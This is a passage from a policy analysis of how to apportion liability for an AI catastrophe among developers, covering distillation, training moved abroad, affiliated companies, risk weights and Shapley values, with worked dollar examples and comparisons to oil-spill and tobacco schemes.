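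Copying without consent is the hardest case. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the companies through IP addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

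These are allegations by a competitor, and the post summarises the evidence without including the logs. Anthropic also used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. But if the allegation against Moonshot is true, it could help explain how the company's Kimi K2.5 model came close to Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capability index with about a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic did not say which Kimi models Moonshot had trained on Claude's outputs.

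A developer that copied a model without permission should be charged for the inherited compute, and the owner shouldn't pay extra for the copy. But if owners could escape all responsibility for copies by forbidding distillation in their terms of service, they could keep selling to customers who were obviously distilling their models. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so owners can sometimes act in time. A scheme could treat an owner that ignored clear signs of copying as if it had sold the outputs for training.

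### What existing rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of the distilled model's total, even if the developer trained the teacher itself. The developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, as with other private synthetic data. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court dividing a loss wouldn't have to follow them.

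A developer that starts from the teacher's weights instead of its outputs must count the compute that produced those weights. In the worked example, a student built from the teacher's weights would have a total of 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times the total for a student trained on the teacher's outputs, although the two might be equally capable.

The EU has a separate test for when a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the modification must generally use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would have used only a tenth of the teacher's compute. The test works badly for distillation because a small amount of compute can transfer a lot of ability.

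The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a firm whose only frontier model was a distilled model that cost $6 million to train would have had no duties.

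The definition of distillation was narrow too. It covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model learns from example answers, and only students that were smaller than their teacher and had similar capabilities. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. That would arguably have fallen outside the definition, as would training a student as large as its teacher.

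Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments in March that removed the distillation clause, and that the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts compute in much the same way as California's S.B. 53. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the student model in the worked example would be below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶.

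The amended law also makes large frontier developers pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering it, but that clause doesn't specify a base. If the regulator chose training compute, it would have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute toward the share owed by the student's developer, though far less money would be at stake than in a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill, by contrast, makes the developer of a teacher model responsible for models distilled from it. A model's chain of development expressly includes the developer of any base model from which it was distilled. A frontier developer's five-year liability for weights it publishes also extends to models derived from those weights.

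This could leave the teacher's developer liable for the whole loss. The chain includes only developers with a training run above the bill's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and companies under common control with them. If the student's firm has never trained anything larger than the student, the bill exempts it. The teacher's developer would then owe the full $100 billion under the bill, rather than the $90.9 billion it would owe if the two firms split the loss in proportion to their own compute. It couldn't recover the money through its contract with the student's firm, because the bill voids any promise by a smaller company to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. Victims could still sue the student's firm under other laws.

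The bill has no exception for a developer whose model someone copied without consent. That developer could argue that its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause of the harm, but it would have to persuade a court. The bill's causal factors work better if the student model's developer is large enough to be in the chain, since a court can consider how much each developer contributed to the capabilities that caused the harm.

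### Cheap students and the other bases

Distillation also changes shares of revenue, tokens and users, because a student is often cheaper to run and costs its developer less to train. Suppose the teacher's firm sells 100 units of tokens a year at $100 million each, for $10 billion in revenue. The student's firm then charges $20 million a unit, takes 40 units of sales from the teacher's firm and attracts 60 units of new use. The teacher's firm now earns $6 billion from 60 units, while the student's firm earns $2 billion from 100. The student's firm has 62.5% of the tokens but only 25% of the revenue. Total revenue has fallen by a fifth, although total use has risen by 60%.

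If the student is as capable as its teacher, a token base reflects the opportunities for misuse much better than revenue or the student's own compute. But it would still leave out the use of private copies if the student's developer published the weights.

Under a usage or revenue base, copying would also raise the teacher's owner's share of liability by a tiny amount. The tokens in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described would count as tokens it had served, the 24,000 accounts could count as users, and any payments would count as revenue.

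### What an auditor could check

The student's own compute is the easiest amount to verify because it appears in the same chip and cloud records as any other training. Payments for a teacher's outputs also leave records. Casper and colleagues point out that the price of purchased queries is auditable even when the buyer can only estimate the compute the provider used to answer them. An auditor could compare the buyer's invoices with the provider's logs, though this would be harder if the buyer used a reseller or false names. Anthropic alleges that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

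The scheme would already have the teacher's training total if the teacher's developer had reported it. Proving that the student learned from that teacher is difficult. Mondaq reports that the EU's template for describing training data requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, to name those models. A false answer could be hard to disprove without the training files, which only the student's developer has.

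Outsiders could look for indirect signs of distillation. The Joint Research Centre's study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute and protecting employees who report violations. Good performance alone wouldn't prove distillation, though, because a developer might have found a better training method.

Measuring how much of the student's ability came from the teacher requires even more private evidence. The most direct test would be to retrain the student without the teacher's outputs and compare the two models, which could take another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the student's developer has the data and code to do this properly, and it would benefit if the test made the teacher look unimportant.

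A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by adding a fixed fraction of the teacher's compute, such as a fifth, to a developer's total whenever the developer deliberately trains on another firm's outputs. The fraction would be somewhat arbitrary, but auditors would only have to establish that the distillation happened. The rule should exclude small amounts of AI-generated text collected by accident from the web, or nearly every developer would be assigned some of its rivals' compute.

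Even counting only a fifth of the teacher's compute would give developers a strong reason to hide distillation. In the two-firm example, admitting it would cost the student's firm $14 billion after a catastrophe, or an expected $140 million a year if the annual chance of one is 1%. The scheme could therefore require developers to keep records of where their training data came from, and count all of the teacher's compute if an auditor found distillation missing from those records. The student's firm would then owe 52.4% of the loss, instead of the 23.1% it would owe if it had disclosed the distillation.

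## Count training abroad and treat related companies as one firm

A developer that can't hide its training may still be able to move it, either to a country whose chips the scheme doesn't count or to a company that the scheme treats as a separate firm.

### Worldwide and domestic bases

Suppose the United States divides a $100 billion loss among four developers that have each done 40 units of training.

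- A is American and does all its training at home.
- B is American but does 30 of its 40 units abroad.
- C is foreign, trains abroad and makes 20% of its sales in the United States.
- D is foreign, publishes its model for free, and has no sales, staff or property in the United States.

A and B each make 60% of their sales in the United States. The scheme could count all four firms' worldwide training compute, count only training on chips located in the United States, or multiply each firm's worldwide training compute by the US share of its sales.

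| Base | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide training | $25 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Domestic training | $80 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Worldwide training scaled by US sales | $43 billion | $43 billion | $14 billion | $0 |

The domestic base is the worst of these. If A copied B and moved 30 units abroad, the models would be just as dangerous, but each firm would owe $50 billion. A would save $30 billion after a catastrophe, or an expected $300 million a year if the annual chance of one is 1%.

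Scaling by sales removes the reward for moving chips. It also avoids charging C for its entire worldwide operation upon its first American sale, a charge that might keep C out of the market. But D owes nothing, however dangerous its model is.

A worldwide base tracks danger better than a domestic one, and it doesn't charge firms twice for the same damage if several countries adopt it. Suppose $60 billion of the damage is in the United States and $40 billion is in Germany. If both countries use worldwide shares and each developer's share is a quarter, each pays $15 billion to American victims and $10 billion to German ones, or $25 billion in all.

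Collecting D's share is much harder. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill applies regardless of where the developer trained the model, provided that a resident of the state suffered the harm, some of the harm happened there, or people there could use the model. The bill therefore addresses who is liable, but a court can't seize property that D doesn't have. Under several liability, the victims would not receive D's $25 billion share.

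Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability confined to one country's territory is increasingly inadequate for AI. In one example, a South-east Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local victims have a fairly clear claim against the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran draws principles such as pooled compensation from nuclear, vaccine and environmental schemes, but does not propose an institution because the political obstacles are so large.

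### Why developers have trained abroad

In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* reports that the drives held 80 terabytes of training data and that the developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers planned to build the model in Malaysia and take it home.

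The developer had used the same data centre the previous July through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking customers more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, thinking this might attract less scrutiny. So the developer moved its training and changed the name on the contract.

Larger companies have trained abroad too. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-east Asia by late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

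The motive in these cases was American export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. There is no comparable record of a developer moving its training to avoid liability, which is unsurprising because no law divides losses by compute. Difficulty building at home could become another motive. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American companies might take over some of the chips in Malaysia because they face logistical and political obstacles to building more data centres in the United States. Power supply would be only one of those obstacles.

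The Chinese cases are therefore good evidence that training can move, but weaker evidence that liability would move it, because a developer that can't get chips at home has a stronger reason to leave than one that faces a higher expected charge. Moving also takes preparation. The engineers' company spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and software because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left China.

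Export controls also give some idea of how companies find another loophole after a government closes one. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, then tightened the rules in 2023 to stop Chinese companies ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many then turned to renting foreign data centres. By October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power and could supply a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

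In November 2026, the United States announced that foreign data centres would need a licence to supply large amounts of AI computing to companies with Chinese owners or headquarters. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are already exploring ways to do so through local entities with no obvious ties to China. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, which wouldn't appear in an American chip maker's sales records.

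A liability statute could skip several of these steps by counting all training a firm directs or pays for, wherever the chips are and whichever company signs the lease.

### Count a model when it arrives

Oil companies could try a similar detour by unloading oil in a country outside a compensation scheme and then bringing it into a member country. The IOPC Funds (2025), international bodies that compensate victims of tanker oil spills, have a rule for this.

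The main fund pays when the shipowner can't, or when the damage exceeds the owner's legal limit, so it resembles Friedman's residual liability. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member country. All pay the same amount per tonne. Under the treaty in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), oil that a ship unloads in a non-member country still counts when somebody first receives it in a member country.

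An AI scheme could copy this by counting a model's training compute when the model first becomes available in a member country, so the developer would gain nothing by training it outside the member countries. This rule would miss models the developer uses only internally, so it should supplement a worldwide count of the firm's training.

The oil treaty also makes governments help with collection. Each government must report which companies owe contributions and how much oil they received. A government that fails to report is liable for any loss this causes the fund. A treaty on AI liability could make governments report developers' compute under the same liability rule, but D's home country would have to join.

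### Cigarette makers outside the settlement

A scheme that can't collect from companies outside it may also help those companies win customers. *Tobacco Settlement* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the 1998 settlement in which four of America's largest tobacco companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years.

The settlement divides the annual payment among the four companies based on how many cigarettes each shipped in the previous year, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010). The states expected the companies to raise prices to cover the cost, which would give an advantage to any maker that hadn't signed. So states passed laws requiring those makers to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, where it stays for up to 25 years in case a state wins a judgment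 against them.

Those laws had a loophole that let an outsider reclaim whatever it had paid above the state's fixed percentage of the national settlement money (12.76% for New York). A company that sold all its cigarettes in New York could therefore get back 87.24% of its escrow payments, while one that sold the same number across the country got nothing back.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2009) includes each group's share of the market:

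| Year | Original four companies | Companies that joined later | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 97.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 2003 | 84.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 2007 | 85.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |

The outsiders' share grew about twentyfold in six years, then fell after states began to close the loophole. The loophole was probably only part of the reason. States also complained that some outsiders weren't paying into escrow at all, and the share later fell partly because General Tobacco joined the settlement in 2004. The figures also leave out many sales on the internet and on Native American reservations.

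New York responded by requiring every cigarette maker to certify each year that it was paying under either the settlement or the escrow law. If a maker hasn't certified, its cigarettes can't get tax stamps, and the state can seize unstamped cigarettes. An AI scheme could similarly prohibit cloud companies and app stores from offering a model unless its developer has certified that it has joined the scheme or set money aside.

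A local seller could also pay on a foreign developer's behalf. International Tobacco Partners, one of the companies that challenged New York's laws, imported cigarettes from an Armenian manufacturer and made the escrow payments on them. A cloud company that sold access to C's model could pay for C in the same way. Neither method would work for D, because people can download its model without going through a seller.

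The settlement also gives states a reason to enforce the rules. If the participating companies lose market share to outsiders, they can cut their payments by 3% for each percentage point lost beyond the first two, so a five-point loss would cut the payments by 9%. The companies must show that the settlement was a significant factor in the loss and that the state failed to enforce its escrow law diligently. In an AI scheme, though, a similar reduction would take money from the victims of a catastrophe because their government failed to enforce the rules.

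### When splitting a firm changes its bill

Under a purely proportional base, a firm gains nothing by splitting itself up. Let *x* be the firm's amount of the base and *R* the total for all the other firms. If the firm splits into two companies with amounts *y* and *z*, where *y + z = x*, the scheme's total remains *x + R*. The two companies' combined share is:

*y ÷ (x + R) + z ÷ (x + R) = x ÷ (x + R)*

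When a firm splits, the resulting companies together owe the same share the firm owed before. If it had 40 units out of 100 and splits them into 25 and 15, the two companies still owe 40% between them. Likewise, a merged firm owes the sum of the shares its parts owed before.

The result depends on every unit costing the same and on every company paying, and real schemes often depart from both conditions.

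A firm could avoid a revenue threshold by splitting up. Suppose a scheme covers only firms with more than $500 million in revenue, and a firm with $900 million shares a $100 billion loss with other covered firms that earn $9.1 billion in total. It owes 9%, or $9 billion. If it splits into two companies with $450 million each, neither owes anything. Splitting is a more extreme way to avoid liability than keeping revenue just below the threshold, because the business doesn't have to shrink.

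**Subsidiaries with few assets.** Suppose a firm with 40 of 100 units transfers 30 of them to a subsidiary that has only $1 billion. After a $100 billion loss, the parent owes $10 billion and the subsidiary owes $30 billion but can pay only $1 billion, so together they pay $11 billion instead of $40 billion. If the parent and the other firms cover the $29 billion shortfall in proportion to their units, the parent pays another $4.1 billion, but the transfer still saves the firm almost $25 billion.

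Equal charges penalise splitting and reward mergers. If four firms share a $100 billion loss equally, each pays $25 billion. If one of them then splits in two, there are five charges of $20 billion, and its two halves together pay $40 billion.

**Rising rates.** A scheme might charge large firms more per unit, perhaps on the assumption that danger rises faster than size. Suppose the first 20 units count once and any further units count double. A firm with 40 units has a weighted total of 60. If its three rivals have 20 units each, it pays half of any loss. If it splits into two companies of 20 units each, they pay a combined 40%.

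An exemption for every firm's first few units also rewards splitting, but the tobacco settlement avoids this by basing its exemption on past market share. Companies that joined early pay nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125% of their 1997 share, whichever is greater. A company formed later has no sales from those years, so splitting wouldn't create a second exemption. But a similar rule for AI would favour established developers over new ones.

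### Which companies count as one

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards the $500 million threshold. Affiliates are entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it, even through intermediaries. The firm with $900 million in revenue would therefore still exceed the threshold if it split into two companies that it controlled.

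The compute threshold has no such rule. Suppose one company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model, and its affiliate uses another 8 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The model's total training compute exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶. But the act defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use, so each company could argue that it used too little. A court might reject that argument, but an apportionment statute should remove the doubt by requiring affiliates' compute to be added together.

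The ARCH bill covers companies under common control only if the control involves day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing AI models. It excludes passive investors, lenders and licensors. This protects a pension fund that owns shares in a laboratory, but it might also exempt a parent company that owns the whole laboratory and leaves its managers alone. The richest company in a group would then have a reason to stay out of safety decisions.

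Splitting could also affect whether the ARCH bill applies. The deaths that a single developer's models cause over twelve months can be added together to reach the bill's threshold of 100. If two unrelated developers' models each cause 60 deaths in unconnected events, neither developer reaches the threshold on deaths.

Tax law often relies on ownership instead, treating companies with enough common ownership as a "controlled group". In a simple version from campaign finance, California Government Code's *Section 82015.5* (2019) combines political contributions from entities with the same majority owner, meaning one that holds more than 50%. An ownership threshold is easy to check but also easy to avoid, for instance by holding exactly 50%, so the section also combines contributions that the same individual, or a majority of the same people, directs or controls.

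The oil funds' treaty combines "associated" companies (subsidiaries and companies under common control) when applying its 150,000-tonne threshold. If two of them each receive 100,000 tonnes in the same member country, both must contribute. If they receive the oil in different member countries, neither has to, because the treaty adds up receipts only within a country. The definition of "associated" also depends on each country's law. Training runs are easier to move than oil terminals, so an AI scheme should use one definition and combine affiliates across borders.

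| Rule | What connects the companies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | Direct or indirect control | Compute has no affiliate rule |
| ARCH bill | Day-to-day authority over AI work | A parent that leaves managers alone |
| California campaign finance | Majority ownership or shared direction | Equal owners who each direct part of the work |
| Oil funds | Subsidiaries and common control | Companies in different countries |

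Even a perfect affiliate test wouldn't make a parent pay for a subsidiary without assets. S.B. 53 uses its affiliate test only to decide which developers face extra duties, and under the oil treaty each company pays only for the oil it received. An AI scheme should make affiliates jointly and severally liable for their group's share. In the earlier example, the victims could then collect the full $40 billion from the parent, if it had the money.

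The best rule is probably to treat companies as one firm if either majority ownership or control connects them, because a developer would find it harder to avoid both tests than one. The rule would exempt investors who have no say in AI work and no exclusive access to the models.

### Joint ventures, licences and mergers

Suppose two developers each own half of a joint venture that trains a model with 20 of the scheme's 100 units. The developers have 30 and 10 units of their own. A majority-ownership test would treat the venture as related to neither developer, and the ARCH bill's test might treat it as related only to whichever developer runs the training. If the venture stands alone and has few assets, most of its $20 billion share goes unpaid. Dividing its units by ownership would raise the developers' shares from $30 billion and $10 billion to $40 billion and $20 billion.

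Dividing the units by ownership alone would assign too few to a partner that owned 10% of the venture but had exclusive use of the finished model. The statute could divide them by ownership or by rights to use the model, whichever gave that partner the larger amount.

A developer can take over most of another company's business through a licence without the two becoming affiliates. Suppose a large developer with 30 units pays a start-up with 20 units for a licence to its model and hires most of its researchers, but buys no shares. The start-up distributes the fee to its investors. None of the tests above reliably connects the two companies, so after a $100 billion loss the start-up still owes $20 billion but has almost nothing left to pay it with.

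When one company passes a model to another, the scheme should also count the model's training compute toward the recipient. If the start-up deletes its copy, the scheme should transfer all 20 units to the large developer, which would then owe half the loss. If both companies keep using the model, the scheme should count the units for both, as it should for a distilled student that is as dangerous as its teacher. The ARCH bill would apply to the large developer if its further training of the model contributed to the harm, but a company that only hosted the model could claim the bill's exemption for deployers.

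Mergers are simpler to handle under a proportional base. When xAI merged with SpaceX, a scheme based on AI compute or AI revenue could have added xAI's total to SpaceX's without changing any other developer's share. Elon Musk was already chief executive of both companies, so SpaceX's revenue may have counted towards xAI's total under S.B. 53's control test even before the merger.

If a group keeps its laboratory as a separate subsidiary after a merger, company law usually protects the parent's other assets from the laboratory's debts. SpaceX's rocket business could be relied on to pay xAI's share only if the statute made the whole group liable. The merged firm's compute total should also include the training both companies did during the measuring period. Otherwise, a developer could erase several years of compute from the count by selling its models and staff to a new company.

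### How easily each base moves

This ranking orders the bases from easiest to hardest to move or divide. It is a judgment based on the evidence above, and it assumes a domestic scheme with no affiliate rules.

| Rank | Base | How a firm could move or divide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model compute | Train on rented chips abroad, or give different training stages to different companies |
| 2 | Cumulative compute | Move training abroad, or transfer whole projects to other companies |
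| 3 | Tokens served | Serve customers from foreign data centres or through a cloud company |
| 4 | Revenue | Record sales through a foreign subsidiary or a partner |
| 5 | Active users | Serve people through another company's product |

Users are last because they stay where they live.

Counting activity worldwide and treating affiliates as one firm would change which bases are hardest to move. Revenue would become the hardest, because group accounts already combine subsidiaries' sales worldwide. Cumulative compute would improve the most, because moving a training run to Malaysia would no longer lower the developer's share of liability unless the developer also hid the run from auditors there.

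## Calculate and combine the shares

Once a scheme has settled what to measure and which companies count as one firm, the calculation is short. In this example, five invented developers must divide a $100 billion loss, so each percentage point costs $1 billion. A sells mostly to consumers and B to businesses. C does research and has no product, D publishes its models' weights, and E makes cheap models by distillation.

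| Base | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compute | 30% | 30% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Cumulative compute | 40% | 30% | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Revenue | 50% | 44% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Tokens served | 55% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Active users | 80% | 8% | 0% | 7% | 5% |

### Why A, B and C move most

A's bill ranges from $30 billion to $80 billion, depending on the base. Most of its users pay nothing and ask short questions, so A has 80% of the users but only 55% of the tokens and half the revenue. One of B's accounts may belong to a bank with thousands of staff, so B owes $44 billion by revenue but only $8 billion by users.

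C owes $25 billion if the base is model compute and nothing if it is revenue, tokens or users. Its share falls to 15% if the base is cumulative compute, because C has trained one large model and little else, while A has trained many.

D's bill varies by only $8 billion across the five bases and E's by only $3 billion, but all five probably undercount both firms. The usage figures exclude copies of D's models on other people's computers, and E's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the model it distilled. Suppose A used 20 of its 40 units of cumulative compute to train that model. Adding a fifth of those 20 units to E's total gives it 7 units out of 104, or 6.7%. Adding all 20 gives it 23 out of 120, or 19.2%.

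### Combine two bases

A scheme could average two bases, much as Friedman's suggested formula mixes compute with revenue. It should average the shares instead of the raw amounts, because FLOP and dollars can't be added. If cumulative compute and revenue count equally, A's share is the average of 40% and 50%, or 45%. The others owe 37%, 7.5%, 8% and 2.5%.

C now pays something despite having no revenue. It would pay nothing if the formula multiplied compute by revenue.

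Combining bases also makes it less profitable to manipulate one of them. If B hid half its revenue, it would save $15.8 billion under a revenue base but only $7.9 billion under the combined one. But auditors have to check two quantities, and a firm has two to manipulate.

No evidence shows that cumulative compute and revenue should count equally. If cumulative compute counted for four-fifths and revenue for one-fifth, C's bill would rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion and B's would fall by $4.2 billion.

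### Apply the risk weights

Suppose a regulator judges that A is more dangerous than its size suggests and B less so. It gives A a risk weight of 1.2, B a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of 1. The calculation is:

1. Multiply each combined share by its weight, which gives 54, 29.6, 7.5, 8 and 2.5.
2. Add the results, which come to 101.6.
3. Divide each result by 101.6, so that the shares again total 100%.

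| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture, no risk weights | $45bn | $37bn | $7.5bn | $8bn | $2.5bn |
| Four-fifths compute, no risk weights | $42bn | $32.8bn | $12bn | $10.4bn | $2.8bn |
| Equal mixture, A at 1.2 and B at 0.8 | $53.1bn | $29.1bn | $7.4bn | $7.9bn | $2.5bn |
| Equal mixture, D and E at 3 | $37.2bn | $30.6bn | $6.2bn | $19.8bn | $6.2bn |

The last row is for a regulator that worries most about missing safeguards. It triples the weights of D, whose users can remove safeguards, and E, whose models may never have had them. A's bill is about $16 billion lower than in the row above, although nothing about A has changed except its weight.

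Only the ratios between weights matter. If the regulator gave every firm a weight of 0.8, nobody's share would change.

The weight should therefore represent danger per unit of the base. Suppose the combined base measures danger correctly until B improves its safeguards and cuts the danger it creates by a fifth. If the annual chance of a $100 billion loss was 1%, B was responsible for $370 million of the $1 billion expected loss. After the improvement, it is responsible for $296 million of $926 million. With a weight of 0.8 for B and 1 for everyone else, B's share is 32%, and 32% of $926 million is $296 million. B's expected charge falls by $74 million, the same amount as society's expected loss, and its rivals' expected charges stay the same.

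Risk weights can have much larger effects if the scheme interacts with other liability rules. Under one rule in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with at least 51% of the fault is liable for all the damages the victim can recover, while one with 50% or less pays only its own part. If a court treated these shares as fault, the risk weights of A and B would together raise A's potential liability to victims from $45 billion to $100 billion. The statute should state that the shares don't trigger such a rule.

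### Who sets the weights, and from what

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for pricing this kind of danger. The government would cover AI disasters too large for insurers and charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run above a threshold. The fee would depend on how risky experts think such a run is and on its "effective compute", meaning FLOP multiplied by an official estimate of how efficient training methods have become.

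Trout wants the risk estimate because charging by size alone does little to encourage safety. The United States charged nuclear operators for a similar government indemnity by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully.

Trout's experts would include the developers themselves, who know the most but want low fees. To encourage honest answers, he would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 30% of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. Because that answer is more common than predicted, the people who gave it earn a reward. In theory, experts earn the most by being honest if they expect enough of the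 others to be honest, so Trout would make sure that most of them were independent.

He suggests that the government could stop developers from understating their own risk by making the rewards much larger, or by ignoring a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee. Ignoring those answers wouldn't be enough when dividing a loss, because a developer also gains by exaggerating the danger its rivals pose. If B persuaded the regulator to raise A's weight from 1 to 1.2, B's own bill would fall from $37 billion to $33.9 billion. A liability scheme could accept evidence from developers but should not let them rate one another.

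Trout would also fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers modest rewards. His survey lets developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. But he accepts that the method needs more testing, and even honest experts can all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

Evaluations and audits give more direct evidence. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that scores each developer's safety practices. The score would affect what the developer pays on catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI already have methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and an industry consortium or a standards authority could combine the results. The article estimates that five developers could at first support at most $500 million of cover,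 a small part of a $100 billion loss, but a regulator could use the same kind of index to set risk weights.

A standards authority would be better for that, because a consortium's larger members could vote to shift costs onto a small member like C. Governments may also have to do some of the testing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that no private evaluator could produce some assessments of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

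Someone also has to inspect the developer, since testing a model shows little about whether the firm would notice a theft. According to a later article by Trout, inspectors at American Nuclear Insurers give each power plant an "Engineering Rating Factor" that helps set its premium. An AI regulator could publish a similar rating for each developer every year, with reasons that the developer could challenge.

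### False precision, gamed tests and hidden incidents

A share of 53.1% implies accuracy to within $100 million, which the evidence may be far too weak to support. If A's true weight could be from 1 to 1.4 and B's from 0.6 to 1, A's bill could be from $45 billion to $61 billion.

This is a good reason to publish the range, but not to abandon the weights. Victims have to collect a definite sum from A, and a scheme without risk weights gives every firm a weight of 1, which is just as precise but does not use the evidence. The regulator could use a few broad bands, such as 0.8, 1 and 1.2, to avoid arguments over small differences. Firms near a boundary would still argue, because with B at 0.8, moving A from 1 to 1.2 would add about $4.5 billion to A's share.

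Gaming the tests is a more serious problem. B could train its model on tasks like those in the test, or submit a version with stricter safeguards than customers get. If that makes the model look safer than it is, and the regulator lowers B's weight from 1 to 0.8 while the others are at 1, B saves $5 billion after a catastrophe, or about $50 million a year in expectation. Trout notes that critics have found similar behaviour in other industries, where some insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

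The regulator should choose the testers, change the tests without notice and test the versions that developers use, including those used inside the laboratory. It could also set a minimum weight of, say, 0.5 to limit what a developer could gain by cheating. But that minimum would undercharge a dangerous firm if its rivals really were ten times safer. The regulator might start with a narrow range of weights and widen it as testing improves.

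Charging for reported incidents would discourage reporting. If reporting an incident raises A's weight from 1 to 1.1 while the others stay at 1, A's share rises from 45% to 47.4%, which costs it about $24 million a year in expectation. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $240 million to make reporting worthwhile.

The regulator would do better not to raise a firm's weight for an incident that the firm reports promptly. It could raise the weight if the firm hides an incident, ignores warnings or lets the same fault cause another incident. A serious incident may still show that a model is much more dangerous than anyone thought. The regulator should then test the model again and base the weight on the results, no matter who reported the incident.

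### Judge causal contribution after the event

A court could instead wait for the catastrophe and then decide how much each firm contributed. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes two Australian decisions that reached different results. In one, the court approved equal shares. In the other, a worker had breathed asbestos dust under successive employers, and the judge refused to divide responsibility equally because the exposures differed in length, intensity and the toxicity of the asbestos.

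The asbestos judge considered much the same factors that a weighted base uses. The length and intensity of exposure measure how much of it each employer caused, and toxicity measures how dangerous each unit was. But the court could examine one worker's history, while an AI scheme sets shares before anyone knows what the catastrophe will be.

Waiting lets the court use the best evidence. If logs prove that an attacker used only A's model, C shouldn't pay for causing the loss just because it did a lot of training. But firms and insurers wouldn't know the shares in advance, and victims might wait years for the court to decide. If the logs are missing, the court would also have to use something like a base.

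A statute could therefore use the published shares by default and let firms override them by proving what happened. This wouldn't work for residual liability, because the firms that pay it didn't cause the harm.

### Use Shapley values

Another alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost. It imagines the firms joining the industry one at a time and records how much each adds to the risk when it joins. It then averages the result over every possible order. For two firms, the calculation for A is:

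*A's value = ½ × (risk A adds when it joins first) + ½ × (risk A adds when it joins second)*

Suppose A alone would create an expected loss of $600 million a year and B alone $300 million. Together they would create $1.2 billion, because attackers can use each model for the part of an attack it does best.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $600 million | $600 million |
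| B, then A | $900 million | $300 million |
| Average | $750 million | $450 million |

A's share is $750 million out of $1.2 billion, or 62.5%, so it pays $62.5 billion of a $100 billion loss and B pays $37.5 billion. A would pay 66.7% if the loss were divided in proportion to what each firm would do alone.

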